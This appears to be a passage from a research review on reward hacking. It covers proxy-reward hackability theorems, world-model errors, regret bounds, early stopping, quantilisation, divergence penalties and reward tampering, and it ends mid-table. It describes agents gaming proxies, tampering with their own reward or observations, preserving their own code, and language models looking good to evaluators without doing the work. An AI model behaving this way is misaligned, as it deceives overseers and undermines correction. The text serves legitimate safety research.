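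The proof is easiest for agents that can toss a weighted coin before the run starts to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions reverse no pair of policies. Then some policy must be best on both, because otherwise a policy that is best on one and a policy that is best on the other would form a reversed pair. For the same reason, some policy is worst on both. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected return rises linearly from the minimum to the maximum on both reward functions.

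Any other policy ties with one of these mixtures on each reward function. Suppose it ties with the mixture at λ = 0.2 on the first function and the mixture at λ = 0.6 on the second. The mixture at λ = 0.4 then beats it on the first function and loses to it on the second, which is a reversed pair. To avoid reversed pairs, every policy must have the same λ on both functions. Each policy then lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both, so the functions rank all policies alike. In the robot's case, cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up the true scale and at the bottom of the proxy's scale. A mixture that follows the best policy only when a die lands on six, and the worst policy otherwise, is a sixth of the way up both scales, so it is worse than cleaning only the kitchen on the true reward but better on the proxy.

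An agent that mixes policies in this way has to remember the result of the toss. Ordinary policies depend only on the current state, so Skalse and colleagues reason about visit counts instead. Inside an open set, the agent can adjust its visit counts slightly in every available direction. Expected return is linear in the visit counts, so each reward function has a flat boundary between the directions that increase its return and those that reduce it. If the two boundaries differ, some directions between them increase one return and reduce the other. If the boundaries coincide and the same side is better for both, linearity ensures that the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

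Scaling, constants and shaping are therefore essentially the only safe differences between a proxy and the true reward when the agent may follow any policy. Rounding, for example, is unsafe because it can change which policy ranks higher. If exam scores are reduced to pass or fail with a pass mark of 50, a student who always scores 50 passes every time, while a student who scores 40 or 90 with equal probability has a higher average, 65, but passes only half the time. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example with a smooth reward and a stepped one.

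The theorem still applies if we ignore bad policies, which a good learning algorithm won't settle on. The policies whose proxy return is within a fixed distance of the best contain an open set, however small the distance. The policies that nearly always take the same action in each state also contain an open set, so the theorem applies to them too.

### Finite sets of policies

The proof fails for a finite set of policies because the set may not contain the required mixture. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can reverse order, so the designer can stop at the first tie. In the cleaning example, the designer can start from (1, 1.5, 2) and slowly raise the value of the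 kitchen. At 2.5, the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together, and no pair of policies has yet reversed order.

As originally stated, the theorem required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. If they do, every reward function ranks the policies in order along the line, in reverse order, or all equal. The simplest case is two policies. If a boat can only finish or stay at the dock, a proxy either agrees with the true reward, reverses it, or ranks the two policies equally, so there is no first tie at which to stop. The condition is easy to meet, and the correction does not change the broader conclusions.

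The finite case may offer little reassurance. Deterministic policies form a finite set, but agents often randomise while they learn. The theorem also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may not be one. Even small environments limit the choice of proxy. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and any reward function that ties three of them ties all four.

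### Errors in a model of the world

An agent can also rank policies wrongly because it mispredicts what its actions will do. This matters most for agents trained inside a world model, a learned simulation of the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the idea of a reversed pair to such models. With the reward held fixed, the real transition probabilities and the model's are exploitable if some policy ranks above another under one set and below it under the other.

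As with reward functions, if two sets of transition probabilities are compared on a set of policies that contains an open set, then either they rank the policies in the same order, or one of them ranks all policies equally, or they are exploitable. The earlier proof for ordinary policies doesn't carry over, because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* looks at how the return changes as the agent slightly adjusts its action probabilities. If some adjustment raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, the model and reality rank the policies on either side of it in opposite orders. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in an open set, the two rankings must agree on all policies, unless one of them ranks all policies equally. This argument also covers reward functions, so it gives a second proof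 of the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

Restricting the policies to a finite set does not guarantee that there is an unexploitable pair of world models that disagree about their ranking. Suppose that, in a world with two states, one policy earns a point at every step, another never earns anything, and a third earns a point in one state only. The third ranks between the other two whatever the transition probabilities are, so all world models give the same ranking and there is no exploitation. Nobody yet knows which tasks and finite sets of policies allow a model to be wrong in some respects without reversing the order of any two policies.

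Small reversals may not matter, so the 2026 work also defines a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is better one way round in reality and the other way round in the model, by more than ε in both cases. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. The models are then guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

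H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

| Largest error in the model (δ) | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.1% | 33 steps | 106 steps |
| 0.01% | 101 steps | 322 steps |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and no policy can earn more than 100 points. To keep reversals below 1 point, the model must be accurate to within about one part in 10,000. Planning ten times further ahead requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. This conflicts with the advice to raise the discount factor towards 1 so that an arbitrary time scale doesn't determine the agent's choices. Raising it also gives errors in the model more time to accumulate.

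The formula gives an upper bound on the size of the reversal. The bound can't be lowered in general, because the reversal reaches it when two models disagree about which of two actions keeps the agent in the rewarding state. In other cases the bound can be much too high. In one of the paper's examples, with a discount factor of 0.9, the largest reversal was 0.66 points and the bound was 8.79. The bound also depends on the model's single worst prediction. If a boat's model is perfect except for an imaginary wall across the channel, its error at the wall is 100%, which reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε steps.

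The definition of ε-exploitable misses some large losses. Suppose one policy's return is half a point higher than another's in the model but 50 points lower in reality. At ε = 1, this pair doesn't count as exploitable, though an agent that maximises its return in the model would still choose the worse policy. The proof of the safe horizon covers such cases by showing that, within the horizon, every policy's return in the model is within ε of its true return, so an agent that picks the model's best policy loses at most 2ε.

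### Whether the standard is too strict

A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which could in principle wash them badly but solve climate change. That policy counts against the proxy because it has a low proxy return and a high true return, even though no training run is going to produce it.

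They add that the case is different for simple policies of this kind. If an agent starts with behaviour that is good on the true reward and poor on the proxy, training may at first raise both returns. The designer comes to trust the proxy, and then the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising. Experiments have shown this pattern, sometimes with a sudden collapse in the true return.

Hackability also poorly predicts whether an agent will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. The theorem implies that, over all policies, each of the nine proxies is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

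The definition could be repaired by ignoring reversals smaller than some margin, or by weighting each reversed pair by the chance that training reaches it, though the weighting requires knowing how training behaves. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts and describes as less strict. Their definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

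Under this definition, a proxy is hacked if optimising it leaves the designer worse off than before, which is closer to what most designers want to know. The proxy that undervalues the kitchen passes this test, because a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house. But the definition isn't more lenient in every case. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1, 1) and the reference robot cleans all three rooms on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth, for an average of 2.7. A robot that maximises (1, 1, 0) may clean only the attic and bedroom, for a true return of 2. The proxy has then been hacked, although it doesn't reverse the order of any two deterministic policies. The definition also doesn't cover training that stops before it reaches the best policy.

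The complaint about strictness is right if someone uses the theorem to predict that a particular agent will go wrong. It does much less to weaken the theorem's negative claim, that a designer can't show that a proxy is safe by comparing rankings alone unless the two rankings are identical. Any further assurance has to come from facts about which policies training will reach, or from limits on how much true return a reversal can lose.

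This matters more for the narrow tasks that Skalse and colleagues discuss. Designers would like to reward a robot for clean dishes without specifying everything else people care about. If the true reward includes those other concerns, the reward for dishes is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, while cautioning against strong conclusions. For a machine that can only move plates, the risk seems small, because most of the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders involve things it can't do. The risk grows as the machine becomes able to carry out more of those policies. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

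## How much a nearly correct reward can cost, and what limited optimisation guarantees

A proxy reward almost never ranks all policies as the true reward does, so designers usually must settle for one that is nearly right. They then need to know the possible regret, which is how much true return the agent can lose by following the best policy under the proxy instead of the best policy under the true reward.

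### A small error everywhere

Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most e for every action in every state. Visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a policy's proxy return and true return can differ by at most e/(1 − γ). The proxy can therefore undervalue the truly best policy by that much and overvalue a worse policy by the same amount. The agent chooses the worse policy only if its proxy return is at least as high, which gives

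regret ≤ 2e / (1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 points. With an error of at most 0.01 in the reward, the agent loses at most 2 points, and with an error of at most 0.1, it loses at most 20. With an error of 0.5, it could lose all 100.

The bound can't be lowered in general. If one endless loop has a true reward of 0.50 per step and another has 0.52, a proxy with errors of 0.01 can give both loops 0.51. An agent that then chooses the first loop loses 0.02 per step, or 2 points in total.

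So approximate agreement can support the third premise, but only if the error is small compared with the available return. Suppose a task's only reward is one point at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, that point is worth 0.37, so the error must be below about 0.002 for the bound to rule out losing all of it.

The bound can be much larger than the actual loss because it uses the largest error anywhere, while the loss depends on the errors in the states the two policies visit. In the original boat race, the proxy gives 10 points for each target, while the reward that matches the designer's ranking deducts 1 point per lap. The two rewards differ by 11 points at the targets and agree everywhere else, so the bound on regret is 2,200. The actual regret is 101, because under the true reward finishing is worth 82 and circling is worth −19.

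Engineers can rarely guarantee that a learned reward's largest error is small. They fit the reward to examples of behaviour and usually measure its average error on similar examples. Suppose the policy that produced the examples took a certain action once in 10,000 steps. The learned reward gives this action 1 point instead of 0 and is right about everything else, so its average error is 0.0001. If the agent can take the action at every step, it will abandon a policy truly worth 99 points for one worth nothing.

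*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in general, training an agent on a learned reward changes which situations arise, so a reward that was accurate on its training data may still produce bad behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy reward differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

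### Mistaking a means for the end

Some errors in a reward are more dangerous than their size suggests. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study people's systematic error of rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. Their example has three states, which we can picture as a ferry's working day.

The ferry waits at a dock, where it earns nothing. At each step there is a small chance, here 1 in 50, that a passenger arrives and boarding begins. The ferry loses 1 point for each step of boarding. If the ferry then moves, it reaches the far bank at the next step, earns 20 points and returns to the dock. If it stays, it goes on boarding. It can also stay at the dock and ignore passengers.

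Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward per step. The best policy always moves. Its round trip takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them at the dock, and earns 19 points, or 0.37 per step. The worst policy boards forever and averages −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer notices that every crossing begins with boarding, and gives 1 point for it instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
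|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Board for ever | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy never crosses the river again and gets the lowest possible true reward. Any proxy reward above 0.39 for boarding has the same effect. Whether the bonus does harm depends on how often passengers arrive. If they arrived after 15 steps on average instead of 50, a round trip would earn 21 proxy points in 17 steps, or 1.24 per step, and the ferry would keep crossing.

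For average rewards the discount factor drops out of the bound, and the regret per step is at most 2e. The proxy is wrong by 2 points at the boarding stage, so the bound is 4 points per step, and the actual loss of 1.37 is within it. The error is a tenth of the 20-point prize but more than five times what the best policy earns per step, because the ferry collects the prize so seldom.

The bound is almost exact when the trap begins to work. Boarding then has a proxy reward of 0.39, which is 1.39 too high. Subtracting 0.70 from the proxy in every state doesn't change any rankings and leaves no error larger than 0.70, so the regret can be at most 1.39, and it is actually 1.37.

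Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version of the ferry result. They define the value of a state as the extra reward, compared with the long-run average, that the best policy will collect from there on. Boarding has a negative immediate reward but a high value, because the prize comes next. Suppose the proxy is a weighted mixture of reward and value. If the prize is large enough and the wait long enough, even a tiny weight on value makes the proxy's best policy the worst one possible. In the ferry example, a weight of about 7% is enough.

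Potential-based shaping can also use value estimates, but it avoids the trap because it gives the ferry no bonus for staying where it is.

Experts make similar mistakes when they write rewards by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to write a reward for a small grid world in which the agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose optimal policies departed significantly from the behaviour they intended.

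Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to score how good each situation was relative to the others, although the algorithm adds the scores up over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for being fed, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. The ranking seems reasonable, but the agent can get about 0.9 per step by standing at the water and drinking, more than it would get by walking to the food and coming back whenever it gets thirsty.

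Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the problem. Usually, people compare pairs of short behaviour clips, and a program fits a reward on the assumption that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider where a clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case in which each clip shows a single move and people judge it by its reward plus the value of the state it reaches. With enough data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. In the ferry example, an agent maximising this reward boards endlessly for any prize above about 1.02 points, which covers almost every prize that would make boarding worthwhile.

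Some agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained to play Atari games with learned rewards behaved in ways that fit this account. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key but stopped at the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, it walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

These cases are suggestive, but the theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect that real learned rewards won't be exact mixtures of reward and value. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy in which the program learns the reward and the value function together, so that it can attribute part of a person's choice to what they expect to happen next.

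### Leaving out something that competes for resources

A proxy may also be nearly right by including most of what matters. At worst, the household robot whose designer forgot the kitchen would leave it dirty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a harsher case, in which everything the designer cares about draws on the same limited resources.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer wants high advertising revenue, good-quality engagement, diverse content and a healthy community, and values the sum of the four scores. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than the community's well-being, so the proxy counts only those two.

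Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each and can't fall below 0, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. But the proxy can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

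Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is and on whether gains in other attributes can compensate. Their main theorem covers worlds in which, for any given total value, one attribute can fall only so far before gains in the others can no longer maintain that total. In these worlds, complete optimisation of any incomplete proxy will bring the total below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

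The bound of 2e/(1 − γ) does not limit the loss here, because the error in the proxy grows without limit as the omitted attribute falls. But the theorem makes strong assumptions, namely that every attribute uses up the shared resource, that more of each is always better, and that the agent optimises the proxy fully. A cleaning reward that omits the kitchen does not meet these conditions unless cleaning the attic makes the kitchen dirtier.

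Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in theory, people can gain from the system if they change the proxy at regular intervals to suit the current state of the world. In the example, the designer could add diversity and well-being to the proxy once the total reached 20. If nobody can change the proxy in time, the designer can instead limit how far the agent optimises it.

### Goodhart's law and early stopping

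The recommendation system first improved and then got worse while its proxy stayed the same. Researchers relate this pattern to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt report that their nine imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five settings. Hacking was worst where the two rewards were negatively correlated, still occurred in some settings where the correlation was positive, and was absent where the rewards were highly correlated.

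*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this with the geometry of visit counts. Imagine a walker in a fenced field who should go as far east as possible but is scored on distance east plus distance north. Walking north-east at first serves both aims, and the walker reaches a fence 10 units east and 10 north of the start, with 20 points. The fence runs roughly north-north-west, so following it to the corner of the field, 5 units east and 20 north of the start, raises the score to 25 but halves the distance east.

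Training moves through the solid of achievable visit counts in much the same way. A step in the proxy's direction also raises the true return as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can no longer move in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. This direction may lower the true return.

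To estimate how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in grid worlds, branching trees and environments with random transitions. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The drops were smaller when the agent was more short-sighted. Random blends may not resemble the mistakes designers make, so the percentage can't be taken as the rate for real tasks.

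Their remedy is to stop training early. It assumes that the designer knows an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, leaving out any differences that don't affect how policies rank. Training continues only while the proxy return rises quickly enough for the distance moved through the visit counts:

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved ≥ sin θ × the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction.

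For the walker, going north-east earns 1.41 points per unit of distance. East is 45 degrees from north-east, so the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1 point per unit. Following the fence earns only 0.45 points per unit, so the walker stops when it reaches the fence.

This rule guarantees that the true return won't fall, whichever reward within the angle θ is the true one. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, as they expect with most algorithms, the stopping point also has the best worst-case return of any policy that training passes through.

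In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the walker example, the rule gives up reward if the designer wanted the walker to go north, which is also 45 degrees from north-east. Following the fence would then have doubled the progress from 10 units to 20, but the rule still stops the walker at the same place. In four out of five experimental cases, there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could not help.

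The experimenters also knew the angle because they had made both rewards, whereas a designer has to estimate it. An overestimate only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but an underestimate may let the agent do as badly as it would without the rule.

Watching the agent and stopping when its behaviour gets worse works only if someone can see the change, and in language models it may not be visible. According to the review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), failures in such models rarely look like a total collapse. The models learn to look good to their evaluators without doing what the developers want.

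### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor's proposal, quantilisation, limits how selective the agent is. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2015 announcement *New paper* uses the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash to illustrate the problem.

A quantiliser starts from a distribution of plans that the designer trusts, such as the plans that human traders might propose. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 10%, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm can be at most ten times as great. If a plan drawn from the trusted distribution has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing the market, a plan chosen by the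 quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The guarantee is unusually broad because the designer doesn't need to describe the harm, or even know that it exists, as long as it is rare or mild among the trusted plans. A quantiliser gives up some performance in return, but perhaps not much. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely trusted plans, with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. A random choice scores about 500 on average, a quantiliser with q at 10% about 950, and a maximiser 1,000. The greater drawback may be that a quantiliser can't use a better plan if the trusted distribution doesn't contain it.

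The guarantee is weak against common loopholes. If 1% of trusted plans exploit a bug that gives them a higher score than all the others, a quantiliser with q at 1% will always exploit it. With q at 10%, it will do so one time in ten. As q approaches zero, the quantiliser becomes an ordinary maximiser.

The risk can compound when an agent quantilises each decision separately. With q at 10%, a dangerous sequence of ten decisions could become ten times as likely at each decision, and so ten billion times as likely overall. Quantilising once over whole plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over those plans, which is harder to obtain.

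Arguments like these support quantilisers more than experiments do. The explainer *explained simply quantilizers* describes them as purely theoretical for now, and notes that the designer can adjust the fraction to trade safety against effectiveness.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a related form of restraint. When they train a model on a reward learned from human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's choices move away from those of an earlier version. Laidlaw and colleagues study when such a penalty protects the true reward and what it should measure.

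As in their definition of reward hacking, they assume that the two rewards are correlated across the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. In one of their tests, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The designer wants shorter commutes but rewards average speed. When all the cars drive as people normally do, higher speeds and shorter commutes go together, so speed is a reasonable proxy. It may stop being one once the automated cars start driving in ways that people don't.

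Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee under this assumption. Rescale both rewards so that, under the reference policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r be their correlation, x the new policy's average proxy reward, and D the distance between the two policies' visit counts. Then

gain in true reward ≥ r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − x²).

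The first part is the gain from what the proxy and the true reward have in common. The second is the most the agent can lose on the rest of the true reward, about which the proxy gives no information. Suppose r is 0.7 and x is 0.9. If the agent moved a distance of 1 to achieve this, its true reward has risen by at least 0.32 standard deviations. If it moved a distance of 2, its true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.65 standard deviations.

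The average proxy reward x can never exceed the distance D. Rearranging the formula shows that an improvement is certain only if x/D is greater than √(1 − r²):

| Correlation under the reference policy | Proxy gain needed, as a share of the distance moved |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 95% |

This is the same condition as the early-stopping rule in a different setting. The correlation r can be treated as the cosine of an angle whose sine is √(1 − r²). Here, though, the correlation depends only on what happens under the reference policy, so a designer could estimate it by having experts judge a sample of ordinary behaviour.

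The distance D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the sum, over all states and actions, of the squared difference between the two policies' visit shares divided by the reference policy's share. Because of the division, the divergence increases sharply when a policy does more of what the reference policy rarely does. Raising an action's share from 1% to 10% adds 0.81, but raising it from 0.01% to 10% adds about 100. The penalty that developers commonly use, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows much more slowly. Applied to the same visit shares, it would add 0.23 and 0.69 for these two changes.

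Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the policies' visit counts, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions they choose in each state. A single different choice can have large consequences. A boat that turns into the loop once and steers normally from there might make almost the same choices as a good racer but end up in entirely different places.

They tested these ideas on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. In each setting, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the reference policy, but training without a penalty destroyed the correlation and left the true reward lower than before. Training with the penalty on visit counts raised the true reward. Penalising differences in actions was less reliable, and in some settings they had trouble finding a penalty that both prevented hacking and allowed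 much improvement.

These results may be somewhat optimistic because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the earlier team chose the strength of the penalty by checking which setting gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward could not do this. Liu and colleagues' own version trains the agent against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They chose this correlation by its worst-case result, and the values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

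In five environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained by the earlier method, and remained competitive on the actual true reward. Their method was designed to maximise worst-case reward, so a second test is more informative. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation, and their agents generally had higher and steadier average rewards.

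Another variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when judged on the features it had been given, but did worse when the true reward included others. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy omitted political costs. A designer who adds assumptions to get a stronger guarantee can therefore still leave out something that matters, which was the original problem.

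No version of the guarantee holds if the agent does something that the reference policy never does. The correlation doesn't limit the error for such behaviour, so the true reward could be arbitrarily low. In principle the penalty for this behaviour is infinite, but in practice a neural network estimates it. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained by the earlier method still entered some regions that the reference policy never visits, because the network had not learned enough. Training the network for longer greatly reduced the problem.

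Even a perfect estimate would rule out good surprises along with bad ones. An agent restricted to its reference policy's moves could have made AlphaGo's move 37 only if that policy already played it occasionally.

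## Agents that interfere with their own reward signal

All the guarantees so far rely on a fourth premise, that the agent receives the number its reward function assigns no matter what the agent does. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* states the underlying requirement that maximising reward solves the intended task only if solving it brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way. The boat race fails this requirement if the boat can award itself points on the scoring computer, even if the scoring rule is exactly what the designer wants.

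### Gaming and tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes reward tampering from gaming, its term for exploiting the kind of loophole that the CoastRunners boat found. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains this program. It can also tamper with the program's input, so that the program calculates correctly from false information.

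Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent might tamper with its reward function by using this bug to set its own score. A self-driving car would be tampering with the function's input if it found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and stopped driving. Rats did something similar in experiments in 1954. They could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode, and they pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

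Gaming and tampering are harder to distinguish formally. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants to give 1 point per step for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. Two squares hold the reward values actually in use, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and stepping on either square flips the value there between −1 and +1. At the start the values wrongly favour rocks, but a user standing on another square corrects them if the agent passes by. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both values to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it observes 2 points per step, while the intended function gives 0.

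This is tampering only because the designer regards those two squares as the reward function. If they were switches in a puzzle game, flipping them would be good play. A Markov decision process doesn't label which parts of the state are scoring equipment, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that one can't identify tampering from an ordinary decision process alone. Real scoring equipment is always part of the agent's environment. To call something tampering, the designer must also list the conditions under which the reward was supposed to be right, such as "the agent doesn't walk around the user".

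Input tampering needs a similar addition. A camera with a picture taped over its lens still shows what is in front of it, but the picture has changed how the camera's image relates to the facts that matter for the task.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which ideal agents would falsify their own observations if they could. Their agents are variants of AIXI that differ in what they maximise. A delusion box sits between each agent and the world. At every step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which applies the program to whatever the world sends back. The program initially changes nothing, and the agent has to discover the box by exploring.

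| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward received | Sets its reward to the maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, as soon as possible, that its goal is met | Produces the shortest observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces observations that are easy to predict |
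| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Avoids constant use of it |

The reinforcement-learning agent can prefer the box without being certain that it exists. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects an average of r if it works honestly in a world with a box. Ring and Orseau consider the case most favourable to honesty, where, if there is no box, honest work earns the maximum and trying to use the box earns nothing. The agent still prefers the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9.

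The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If the real goal takes 10 steps and faking it takes 3, the agent uses the box as soon as its probability exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it wrote the box's program itself, so it would learn little about the outside world from the output. It is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. However, it is of little use for winning a boat race, because its only goal is to learn.

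An agent that already receives the maximum reward may not be harmless, because it could still lose that reward. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified world that can rewrite the agent's code, where the only alternative to the original program always earns zero. In that world, the reward maximiser's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The reward maximiser also stays well informed, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems, and the results concern agents that no computer could run.

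### When the observed reward may be false

If rewards can be false, perhaps the agent should treat them as evidence about the true reward rather than maximise them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea in a corrupt-reward decision process, a Markov decision process with a corruption function added. This function takes a state and its true reward and gives the reward that the agent observes there. The agent sees only observed rewards, but its regret depends on the true ones.

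In the framework's example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The framework covers badly written rewards as well as faulty sensors and tampering, so the boat's lagoon also counts as a corrupt state. The framework therefore groups failures of the third and fourth premises together.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps and can spend each one showering or baking cakes. Its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes. A robot that showers for k steps earns k if both readings are right and 100 − k if both are wrong. The most it could earn is 100 in either case, so it minimises its worst-case regret by splitting its time equally, which gives a regret of 50 whether the readings are right or wrong.

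The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves identically, and its true returns in the two worlds add up to the number of steps.

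Designers usually know more than that about their sensors, so Everitt and colleagues consider easier cases, where at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and many states have high rewards. An agent that maximises observed reward may still lose 1 − 1/n points per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it may lose 0.9 out of a possible 1.

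An agent that maximises its estimate of the *true* reward can do equally badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best given its readings. But it could get the same readings in a world where that state is the worst and the state with the lowest reading is the best, even if only those two states are corrupt. Treating rewards as evidence doesn't help if the agent has no evidence about which readings are false. A limit on the size of the errors would help, because regret is bounded when the error is small everywhere, but Everitt and colleagues point out that all their examples violate such a limit.

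In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes in the kitchen can contradict a false reading in the shower. It helps to give the agent what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, which lets it learn about one state while it is in another, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile.

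In one example, a robot can be in either of two states, such as the kitchen and the shower. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of them corrupts its readings.

| Feedback | Readings in the kitchen | Readings in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | kitchen 0 | shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
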